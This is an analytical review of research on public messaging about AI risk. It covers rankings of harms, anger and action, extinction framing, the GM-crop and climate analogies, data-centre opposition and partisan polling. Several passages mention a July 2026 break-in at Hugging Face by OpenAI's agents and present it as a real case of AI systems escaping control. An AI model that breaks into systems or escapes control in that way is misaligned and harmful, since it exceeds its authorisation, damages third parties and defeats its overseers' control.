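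The proposal lists Social Change Lab's recent funders, including the Climate Emergency Fund and two Joseph Rowntree organisations, but it doesn't show who paid for the trial. The lab also advises campaigners, so it has a professional interest in finding a harm that people will mobilise over, though not in finding any particular one.

### Why the two rankings differ

| | Seismic Foundation and partners | Social Change Lab |
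|---|---|---|
| People | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| What they did | Picked the best and worst of four messages | Read about AI harms |
| What the researchers measured | Which messages people thought would move them | Willingness to act, and signatures on a petition |
| Environmental harm | Not offered | First |
| Jobs | First | 58 out of 100 |
| Extinction | Last | Last, at 14 out of 100 |

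The simplest explanation for the two tests having different winners is that Seismic didn't include the environment as a theme. If it had, jobs might have come second. In both tests, jobs did better than extinction.

The tests also took place in different countries at different times. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and living costs made Americans especially sensitive to messages about jobs. In Britain, the trial overlapped with the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. In the week of heaviest coverage, participants expressed more anger about child safety in their written answers. A trial a few months later might have ranked the harms differently.

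People can find a message compelling without being willing to act on it. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way could find the jobs message most compelling and still see no reason to write to a politician. By contrast, someone worried about a data centre's use of water can't solve the problem by retraining.

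Worry is also different from willingness to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported Social Change Lab's finding that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and inferred that it was the harm most likely to prompt protest. But people most wanted to act on environmental harm. Similarly, slightly more people in Seismic's five-country survey worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), while in the British trial relationships scored 20 points lower than jobs on willingness to act.

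Recent campaigns seem to fit the British ranking. About 300 people joined PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre proposed for a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project was abandoned. However, signing a petition takes much less time than marching, so the difference in commitment is smaller than the difference in numbers.

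### The role of anger

In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. Social Change Lab had expected anger to matter. In its essay for Waging Nonviolence nine months earlier, it had called anger the most obvious ingredient of a movement.

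Anger predicted action but may not have caused it, because the lab could decide what people read but not how angry it made them. Those who became angry may already have distrusted technology companies or often signed petitions. To test whether anger causes action, researchers would have to describe the same harm in two ways, one more infuriating than the other, and compare how many people sign after reading each.

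Harms with an obvious culprit may have done well because people get angrier when they know whom to blame. A company chooses to build a data centre and an employer chooses to replace staff, whereas extinction can sound like an accident. Campaigners can present extinction as the result of a choice too, by complaining that AI companies never asked for the public's consent, but neither ranking shows whether that message would do better than a frightening one.

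*AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) summarises earlier findings that anger or distress can move people to act if they have a target and believe action will work, but can make them withdraw if the effort seems futile. An angry message about AI might therefore need to mention a vote, a date or a small victory elsewhere. These findings are about climate change, though, and the trial's results don't show whether the effect of anger about AI also depends on hope.

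### Why extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by holding more tightly to their existing view of the world. A person who hears that AI will kill everyone might dismiss the claim because it is unbearable. The theory is contested. In a 2022 project called *Many Labs 4*, researchers at 17 laboratories could not reproduce one of its classic results.

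The movement against nuclear weapons is a difficult case for this explanation, because it mobilised huge numbers of people over a threat of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was less abstract, because many people in the 1980s remembered bombed cities and everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But that reply is about how familiar the threat was, and if avoiding thoughts of death were the main obstacle, vivid memories of bombing should have made people more defensive.

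People may also feel little urgency about extinction because they misjudge exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is eight times as large after a year and 512 times as large after three. A person who saw the first year's growth and expected the same amount each year would predict only 22 times. Experiments have found this error even in highly educated people. It could make warnings about self-improving AI, such as the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, sound absurd. But it can't easily explain why people rank extinction below jobs, which came first in Seismic's test. People who underestimate AI's progress should also underestimate how many jobs it will take.

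The last explanation is that people don't connect extinction with their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine their child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This explanation fits both rankings better than the others. However, the finding was about memory, and people can remember a danger without acting on it.

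Climate research offers some support for making a danger personal. Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 ways of motivating 7,624 people. Emphasising social relevance did most to get people to share articles and petitions, while making them think about the future did most to encourage actions such as donating and volunteering. A distant danger can evidently motivate people if they can picture the future it threatens. However, climate change has already caused floods and fires, which help people picture what comes next.

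### When people read about catastrophe

Experiments with a control group suggest that warnings of catastrophe persuade people. Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

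The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk of an AI existential catastrophe "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's, though it should have been higher than the control group's if people had protected themselves by dismissing the danger. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

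All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could easily have been due to chance. Support depended partly on whether people thought regulation would work, which may have helped the hopeful article. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in development the most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to support a pause. Fear may therefore help a campaign for a pause more than a campaign for regulation.

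The effects on engagement were smaller. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI. Johanna measured agreement and intentions, but didn't offer participants a petition to sign. This may explain why fear had an effect in her study, while only anger predicted action in the British trial.

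Lightspeed Grants partly funded the study. Johanna asks readers to treat it with caution because she tested too many things without firm predictions and had only one summer. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles could have influenced the results.

A longer conversation may persuade people more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds least. But the study had no comparison group, and an audience that starts at 50% is very different from the general public, so the result shows at most what willing listeners may conclude after an evening on the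 subject.

None of these studies compared a message about catastrophe with one about jobs or children, so they don't contradict the rankings. They also don't show that campaigners have to win the argument about extinction before they can win support for rules. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that Americans supported six AI policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want only agreement with such measures could leave extinction out, but those who want to halt all advanced AI probably can't, because a halt is hard to justify by citing a harm such as data centres' water use.

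### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, people shown headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported the results in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They were testing a concern raised by critics such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who fear that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI causes now.

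This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers, and good news for campaigns that want to mention several harms at once. But legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space, and a survey experiment can't show whether a parliamentary hearing on extinction replaces one on police software. Critics are often worried about this kind of competition, so the evidence only partly rebuts their concern.

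### Stories about one victim

How a campaign describes a harm may matter, as well as which harm it chooses. In a study led by Tabi Ward for her honours thesis, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk. The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem.

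All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because people found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one set in an imagined future, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Campaigners who worry about catastrophe could therefore tell stories about single victims too, since readers can care about the victim of an imagined event. However, a chemical attack is much easier to picture than extinction, and Ward's study measured concern rather than action.

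Seismic's results seem to conflict with this. Among its messages about jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than storytelling, and the AI therapist line that did so badly also told a story. But Ward's participants read a whole story, while Seismic's read a single sentence, which leaves little room to make anyone care about a character. Campaigners should probably not use victims' stories in formats as short as a placard.

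Activists also point to real victims. Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit, was arrested after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. In its Waging Nonviolence essay, Social Change Lab says his case helped activists force cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban, the best known, in 2019, and police arrested Williams in 2020, so his case can't have caused that ban, though it may have helped later campaigns.

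### Whether concern about loss of control has fallen

One argument against extinction messages is that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as the warnings multiplied. The cited source is the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries. If the figures are correct, they would suggest that the warnings had failed or even backfired.

Seismic's own researchers, Trippenbach and colleagues, instead write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. They cite a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's from 2025. They argue that extinction messages don't work, so they would have had good reason to report a collapse in concern if their survey had found one.

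The five-country survey also took place only once, in June 2025, so any fall over two years must come from a comparison with someone else's poll. The two polls may have counted answers differently, as with Pew's and Gallup's figures on confidence. If 36% of people were very concerned and another 24% fairly concerned, one report could give 36% and another 60%, although nobody had changed their mind. This may not explain the 36%, but the claim needs two surveys that asked the same question.

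Later American polling doesn't suggest a collapse in concern either. The Fox News poll of March 2026 still found about half of voters highly concerned about AI taking control. Concern does not seem to have clearly risen or fallen by the time Seismic's researchers wrote. Even if it stayed level, the warnings may have had an effect, because without them people might have worried less as they got used to chatbots.

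## Whether broad support survives coalitions, party politics and events

Polls in the United States and Britain show large majorities for strict rules on AI. That support could weaken if campaigners form alliances with groups that have different goals, or if one party adopts the cause and the other rejects it. It could also grow quickly after a shocking event. In the late 1990s, European opinion turned against genetically modified (GM) crops within about three years, and governments stopped approving new ones.

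### The European campaign against GM crops

GM crops once attracted much the same excitement as AI. In the early 1990s, according to Rachel Schurman and William Munro's history *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), scientists, journalists and investors expected genetic engineering to raise harvests, produce better medicines and make large profits. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Critics such as the German Green Party had raised doubts since the 1980s, but most of the public did not know what the technology was.

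Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Environmental groups, consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups joined the campaign. Their protests were small but designed for cameras. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices.

The campaigners pressured shops as well as politicians. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets asking supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland dropped them in March 1998, and the other large European supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. Politicians could then see that shoppers would not miss the products.

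Several national governments, some of which included Green parties, had already banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries declared that they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules, which created a de facto moratorium. It lasted for several years, and its effects were still visible in 2018, when European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

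The campaign against GM foods succeeded even though most scientists consider the GM foods on sale as safe as other foods. Campaigners can therefore stop a profitable technology whether or not it is dangerous.

### Framing or mad cow disease

Critics of GM crops had argued their case for about a decade before opinion moved, so their message alone can't explain the change. After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. GM crops began arriving in Europe that year. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

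Campaigners linked genetically modified food to mad cow disease, although the two were unrelated. They did this partly with the word "Frankenfoods", which made the food sound unnatural. Newspapers dramatized the risks and said little about the benefits.

The United States is a rough comparison. Americans heard about Dolly too, but most accepted GM crops, or at least did not organise against them. They had not been through a food scandal like Britain's, and their country had no Green party in government and no rule that let a few states block an approval.

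Campaigners also stepped up their protests just as the scandals broke, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. But the arguments had changed less than the circumstances, which suggests that events and political institutions mattered more than wording. Framing probably mattered most in turning general distrust of food officials into opposition to one product.

### The advice to stress injustice

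When the first protests about AI catastrophe began in 2023, some of their supporters looked to the GM campaign for lessons. They advised protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice.

Campaigners can ask people to weigh a risk, with a slogan such as "10% chance of extinction is too high", or they can use an injustice message, which identifies a wrong and who is committing it. Protesters against genetically modified crops called Monsanto "Monsatan". AI protesters often blamed an arms race or "Moloch", a mythical monster whose name some people in AI safety use for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They could instead point to executives who keep building a product that they say might kill everyone.

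The advice draws on the sociologist William Gamson, who argued that abstract talk of indirect future effects may convince people without stirring them. It also fits the British trial in which anger was the only emotion that predicted action on AI. But anti-GM campaigners never tested their insults against a calmer message, so we can't tell from their success whether the insults helped. They also had no allies inside Monsanto to alienate, while AI campaigners depend on employees of AI companies for much of their information.

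Several facts behind the 2023 comparison are now out of date:

- **Political allies.** In 2023 few politicians, if any, supported a pause. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill that included one.
- **Lobbying.** The AI industry then seemed to spend no more on politics than biotechnology firms had, which was over $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future alone began with more than $100 million.
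- **Commercial pressure.** OpenAI was losing money on ChatGPT and seemed unlikely to care about a boycott. By June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), so they have more reason to worry about customers.
- **A shocking event.** There had been nothing comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

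One fact has hardly changed. Very few Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in 2023, and very few do now.

### Opposition to data centres

The largest popular resistance to AI today is opposition to data centres. By one count, more than 800 local groups in 49 American states were organising against them in 2026. In May of that year, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community.

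Pennsylvania has had many of these disputes. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that about 300 people in Hampden Township signed a petition against a zoning change, and that all seven commissioners then voted against the change. The Bucks County Beacon reported that organisers who went door to door in rural Montour County said they had collected more than 14,000 signatures. WHYY's *Upper Merion board denies hyperscale data center campus near King of Prussia* reports a petition with more than 17,000 signatures.

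| Place | Signatures against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hampden Township | About 300 | Commissioners rejected the zoning change |
| Plymouth Township | More than 1,000 | The developer withdrew over a legal problem |
| Montour County | More than 14,000 | Commissioners refused to rezone the farmland |
| Upper Merion | More than 17,000 | The board refused the plan |

The numbers are a poor measure of local opinion. Montour County has only about 18,000 residents, including children, so many of the people who signed probably live elsewhere.

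Residents mostly object to pollution, noise, water use and higher electricity bills. In Archbald they also feared for wildlife, according to DeSmog's *Pennsylvania Town Votes Buzzer-Beater ‘No’ on Data Center Mega-Project* (2026). Their demands are also local. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Coventry is considering new data center rules after outcry* (2026) describes townships writing rules for future proposals. Pennsylvania law generally requires municipalities to allow every lawful use of land somewhere, so such rules mostly decide where a data centre goes and how it operates, and they don't cover what its computers do.

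Many of the victories may also be temporary. One developer planned to appeal after officials refused its 1.9 million square foot data center at a former state hospital, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Officials deny controversial 1.9 million square foot data center proposed for Pennhurst* (2026).

The protests could still help campaigns on AI risk. If enough towns refuse projects, companies will have to build more slowly or pay more, although they can look for land in other states or countries. Residents also learn how to organise. In East Whiteland, opponents of one project collected at least 500 signatures and put a question on the November 2026 ballot about adding two elected supervisors to the township's board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People who have changed their local government once may be willing to contact Congress about AI, but nobody seems to have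 measured how many do.

### A march and a petition

PauseAI's London march drew about 300 people, while the Pennsylvania petition gathered over 1,800 signatures. Some campaigners take this gap as proof that people mobilise over local harms but not over extinction.

In-person turnout is a fairer comparison. Hundreds of residents filled the room for the Plymouth Township hearing, according to MONTCO.Today's *Organizers Celebrate Small Win in Fight Against Conshohocken Data Center* (2025). That is close to the size of the London march, and it is impressive for a township because the march could draw on a city of nine million.

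Only some of the marchers came because of extinction risk. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and each group brought about the same number of people. Pull the Plug put the crowd at 500.

The result also depends on which petition is chosen. Hampden's petition had about as many signatures as the march had marchers, while Upper Merion's had nearly 60 times as many. A petition also may not have caused the victory that followed it. In Plymouth Township, the developer had no valid agreement to buy the site, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Conshohocken-area AI data center proposal abruptly withdrawn over legal issues* (2025) notes that he could apply again at any time. The head of Upper Merion's board complained that the plan there lacked necessary details.

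The biggest difference between campaigns against data centres and PauseAI's campaign is who can grant their demands. A township board can refuse a data centre at a single meeting, and its members answer to local residents. PauseAI wants a treaty, which rival powers would have to agree on. People may be readier to act against data centres because they can win. A campaign about AI and jobs that demanded a treaty might attract no more marchers than one about extinction.

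### Allies who disagree about facts and remedies

A campaign on AI risk that joins the data centre protests will have allies whose claims it may not believe. Virginia Marcille-Kerslake of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, which took credit for mobilizing opposition in Hampden, calls data centres a "water and energy guzzling industry". Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, far below 0.1% of the water the country draws each year. But one large site can strain a small town's supply, and the power stations that serve it also use water.

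Both sides can therefore be right, but about different places. A campaigner who thinks an ally's claim is exaggerated still has to repeat it, keep quiet or correct the ally in public. The first two are awkward for someone who asks the public to trust her about extinction.

The allies may also want different remedies. The groups that opposed GM crops had different motives, but fewer GM crops would have satisfied all of them. The possible allies on AI are harder to satisfy together:

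| Ally | What would satisfy them | Would training of stronger models continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Residents near a planned data centre | A refusal or a different site | Yes |
| Artists | Consent and payment for the use of their work | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Opponents of autonomous weapons | A ban on those weapons | Yes |
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses the most advanced systems | No |

The companies could settle with the first three groups one at a time, by moving a building or paying for a licence, which would leave PauseAI alone again. Leicht warned of a different danger, that such allies would take over the movement.

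Distrust between the groups is another obstacle. In 2023 the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, dismissed fears of extinction as junk science paid for by companies. The joint march in London suggests that some groups can now set such disputes aside for a day, but agreeing on a bill is harder.

A narrow cause can lead to a broad law. After 14-year-old Molly Russell took her own life in 2017, her father campaigned against the self-harm material that social media had shown her. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 went well beyond that material and gave a regulator powers over online platforms generally. A law on chatbots and children could similarly create inspectors who later examine more dangerous systems. However, a law about products for sale might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

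### How climate change became partisan

Climate change was not always a Democratic issue in the United States. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. In 1997 about half of the voters in each party told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

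Politicians drove the parties apart on climate change even as the scientific evidence grew stronger. Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president, became the best-known campaigner on the issue, while think tanks with industry funding gave Republicans reasons to doubt it. *Party Cues in the News*, by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found evidence that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic politicians who called for action, and not only to doubts from their own side.

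If public opinion on AI works the same way, a bill could lose Republican voters because of who proposes it. That makes Sanders a particularly risky sponsor, although he also brings publicity that a little-known senator could not.

Americans are less divided by party on AI than on climate. The table combines figures from Pew, Data for Progress and a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, whose results by party appear in Konduparty (2026).

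| 2026 question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and climate policy are very important to my vote | 66% | 15% | 51 points |
| AI is very important to my vote | 54% | 34% | 20 points |
| Worried that AI could cost someone in my household their job | 61% | 47% | 14 points |
| Support a ban on superintelligence and a pause | 72% | 63% | 9 points |

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do and give it more weight when they vote, though the parties are close together on at least one strict policy. Democratic politicians therefore have more to gain from raising the subject, but the more they do so, the more Republican voters may come to see it as a Democratic issue.

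Republican leaders are split on AI, though they largely agree on climate. Trump opposes slowing AI down, while Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon attack the companies that build it. Trust in government differs by party. CBS News found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Those answers could reverse under a Democratic president, as views of other institutions have.

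### Engagious's tests on conservatives and liberals

The research firm Engagious tried to write a message that would work with both conservatives and liberals. In July and August 2026 it played scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports success with a script that starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes the Hugging Face break-in, moves on to future catastrophe and ends with specific laws.

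The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced them with the story of the break-in, and people in both groups began to find catastrophe plausible. Most had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

Conservatives accepted regulation reluctantly. They preferred specific measures, such as government tests of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals, including a woman who asked "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that the government would enforce any rules competently.

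Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their scores, so readers can't check how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was. The August script also added an admission that AI risk sounds like a Hollywood film, and replaced a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. Participants had also just heard about several other dangers from a firm that wanted to persuade them, which is not how most people come across a news story.

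### British parties and the UK AI Compass

In Britain, concern about AI is common on both the left and the right. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) found that 79% of voters who had left Labour for the Greens were concerned about AI, as were 74% of those who had left for Reform UK, compared with 58% of those who had stayed with Labour. Stone drew on five focus groups and a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, which is also the source of several British figures given earlier.

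He also sorted respondents into six groups by their attitudes. Almost everyone in the most worried group, the "Alarmed Populists", was concerned about AI, and 89% thought it was moving too fast. Of the group, 28% supported the Greens and 25% supported Reform, so a campaign that allied itself with either party would risk losing many of the people most worried about AI.

Stone's case for the message about billionaires, which appealed to voters in both parties, is based on a question in which people chose between limiting the "unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business to drive growth.

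| Voters | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

The question did not mention AI, so the results show that billionaires are unpopular in most parties but not that blaming them would win support for an AI law. A better test would show everyone the same AI bill and add the billionaire message for only some of them.

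Patriotic language divided people more. One of the five recorded messages Stone played opened by praising British workers, then attacked global corporations. Alarmed Populists gave it 79 out of 100, while the "Hopeful Regulators", a younger group that trusts government more, gave it 70. In the focus groups, several professionals disliked the opening but liked the demand. One of them, an employment lawyer, suggested keeping the substance but replacing the patriotic opening with one about workers in call centres, hospitals and warehouses.

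| Message | Average rating after reflection |
|---|---|
| AI companies should need creators' consent and pay them | 75.4 |
| An independent regulator should be able to switch off unsafe systems | 72.7 |
| Workers and unions should have a say | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control and prevent runaway risks | 70.4 |
| Support innovation, with clear rules based on risk | 67.1 |

Ten seconds in, listeners rated the message about runaway risks 54, barely above the neutral score of 50, while they rated the other four messages above 61. They rated it much higher once they had time to think, and among Alarmed Populists its rating rose from 54 to 77. Stone concludes that the message fails to move important parts of the public. That conclusion seems too strong, because the message finished only about two points behind the one about an independent regulator, though a slow start would matter in a short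 advertisement.

The survey also can't support Stone's claim that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map". People who leave a governing party may be unhappier about many things, and very few respondents named AI as a priority, compared with 29% who named the cost of living. His question about strong laws was also one-sided, because the only alternative it offered was to trust companies, with no option for modest rules.

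### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed opinion

The break-in of July 2026 gave campaigners a real case of AI systems escaping control. Polls taken afterwards show a public more hostile to AI, but opinion had been turning against it for some time.

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Americans' views of AI were becoming more negative as they used it more. In June, Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of Americans were worried about the growing use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. Semafor reports that in the Bentley and Gallup survey, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

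Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) gives the clearest reading of opinion after the break-in. In August 2026, 30% of Americans said AI made them angry, up from 19% in late 2024. In the same survey, 59% wanted strict regulation, while 25% wanted as little as possible to promote innovation. The 11-point increase in anger is large, but the two readings are more than a year and a half apart. If anger had risen steadily, only about half a point of the increase would have come in the last month.

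Few of Engagious's participants knew about the break-in until the firm told them, so it probably had less effect on the country than on them. To use invented figures, if the story raised support for strict rules by 10 points among people who heard it, but only one in five did, national support would rise by two points, which is within the margin of error of most polls. By contrast, almost everyone in Britain heard about mad cow disease, and most had eaten beef.

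Campaigners can therefore tell people about the break-in, as anti-GM groups did with scandals much less related to their cause, rather than wait for it to change opinion by itself. Those groups already had organisations and allies when the scandals came. PauseAI's British branch plans to call a protest as soon as an AI disaster happens, but in early 2026 it estimated that only about 100 volunteers would reliably turn up to its events.

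Researchers may be able to measure the break-in's effect better if the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeats a survey from earlier in 2026. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, using many of the same questions. The second round ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in. Another round would let researchers compare any change since July with the change already under way in the spring.
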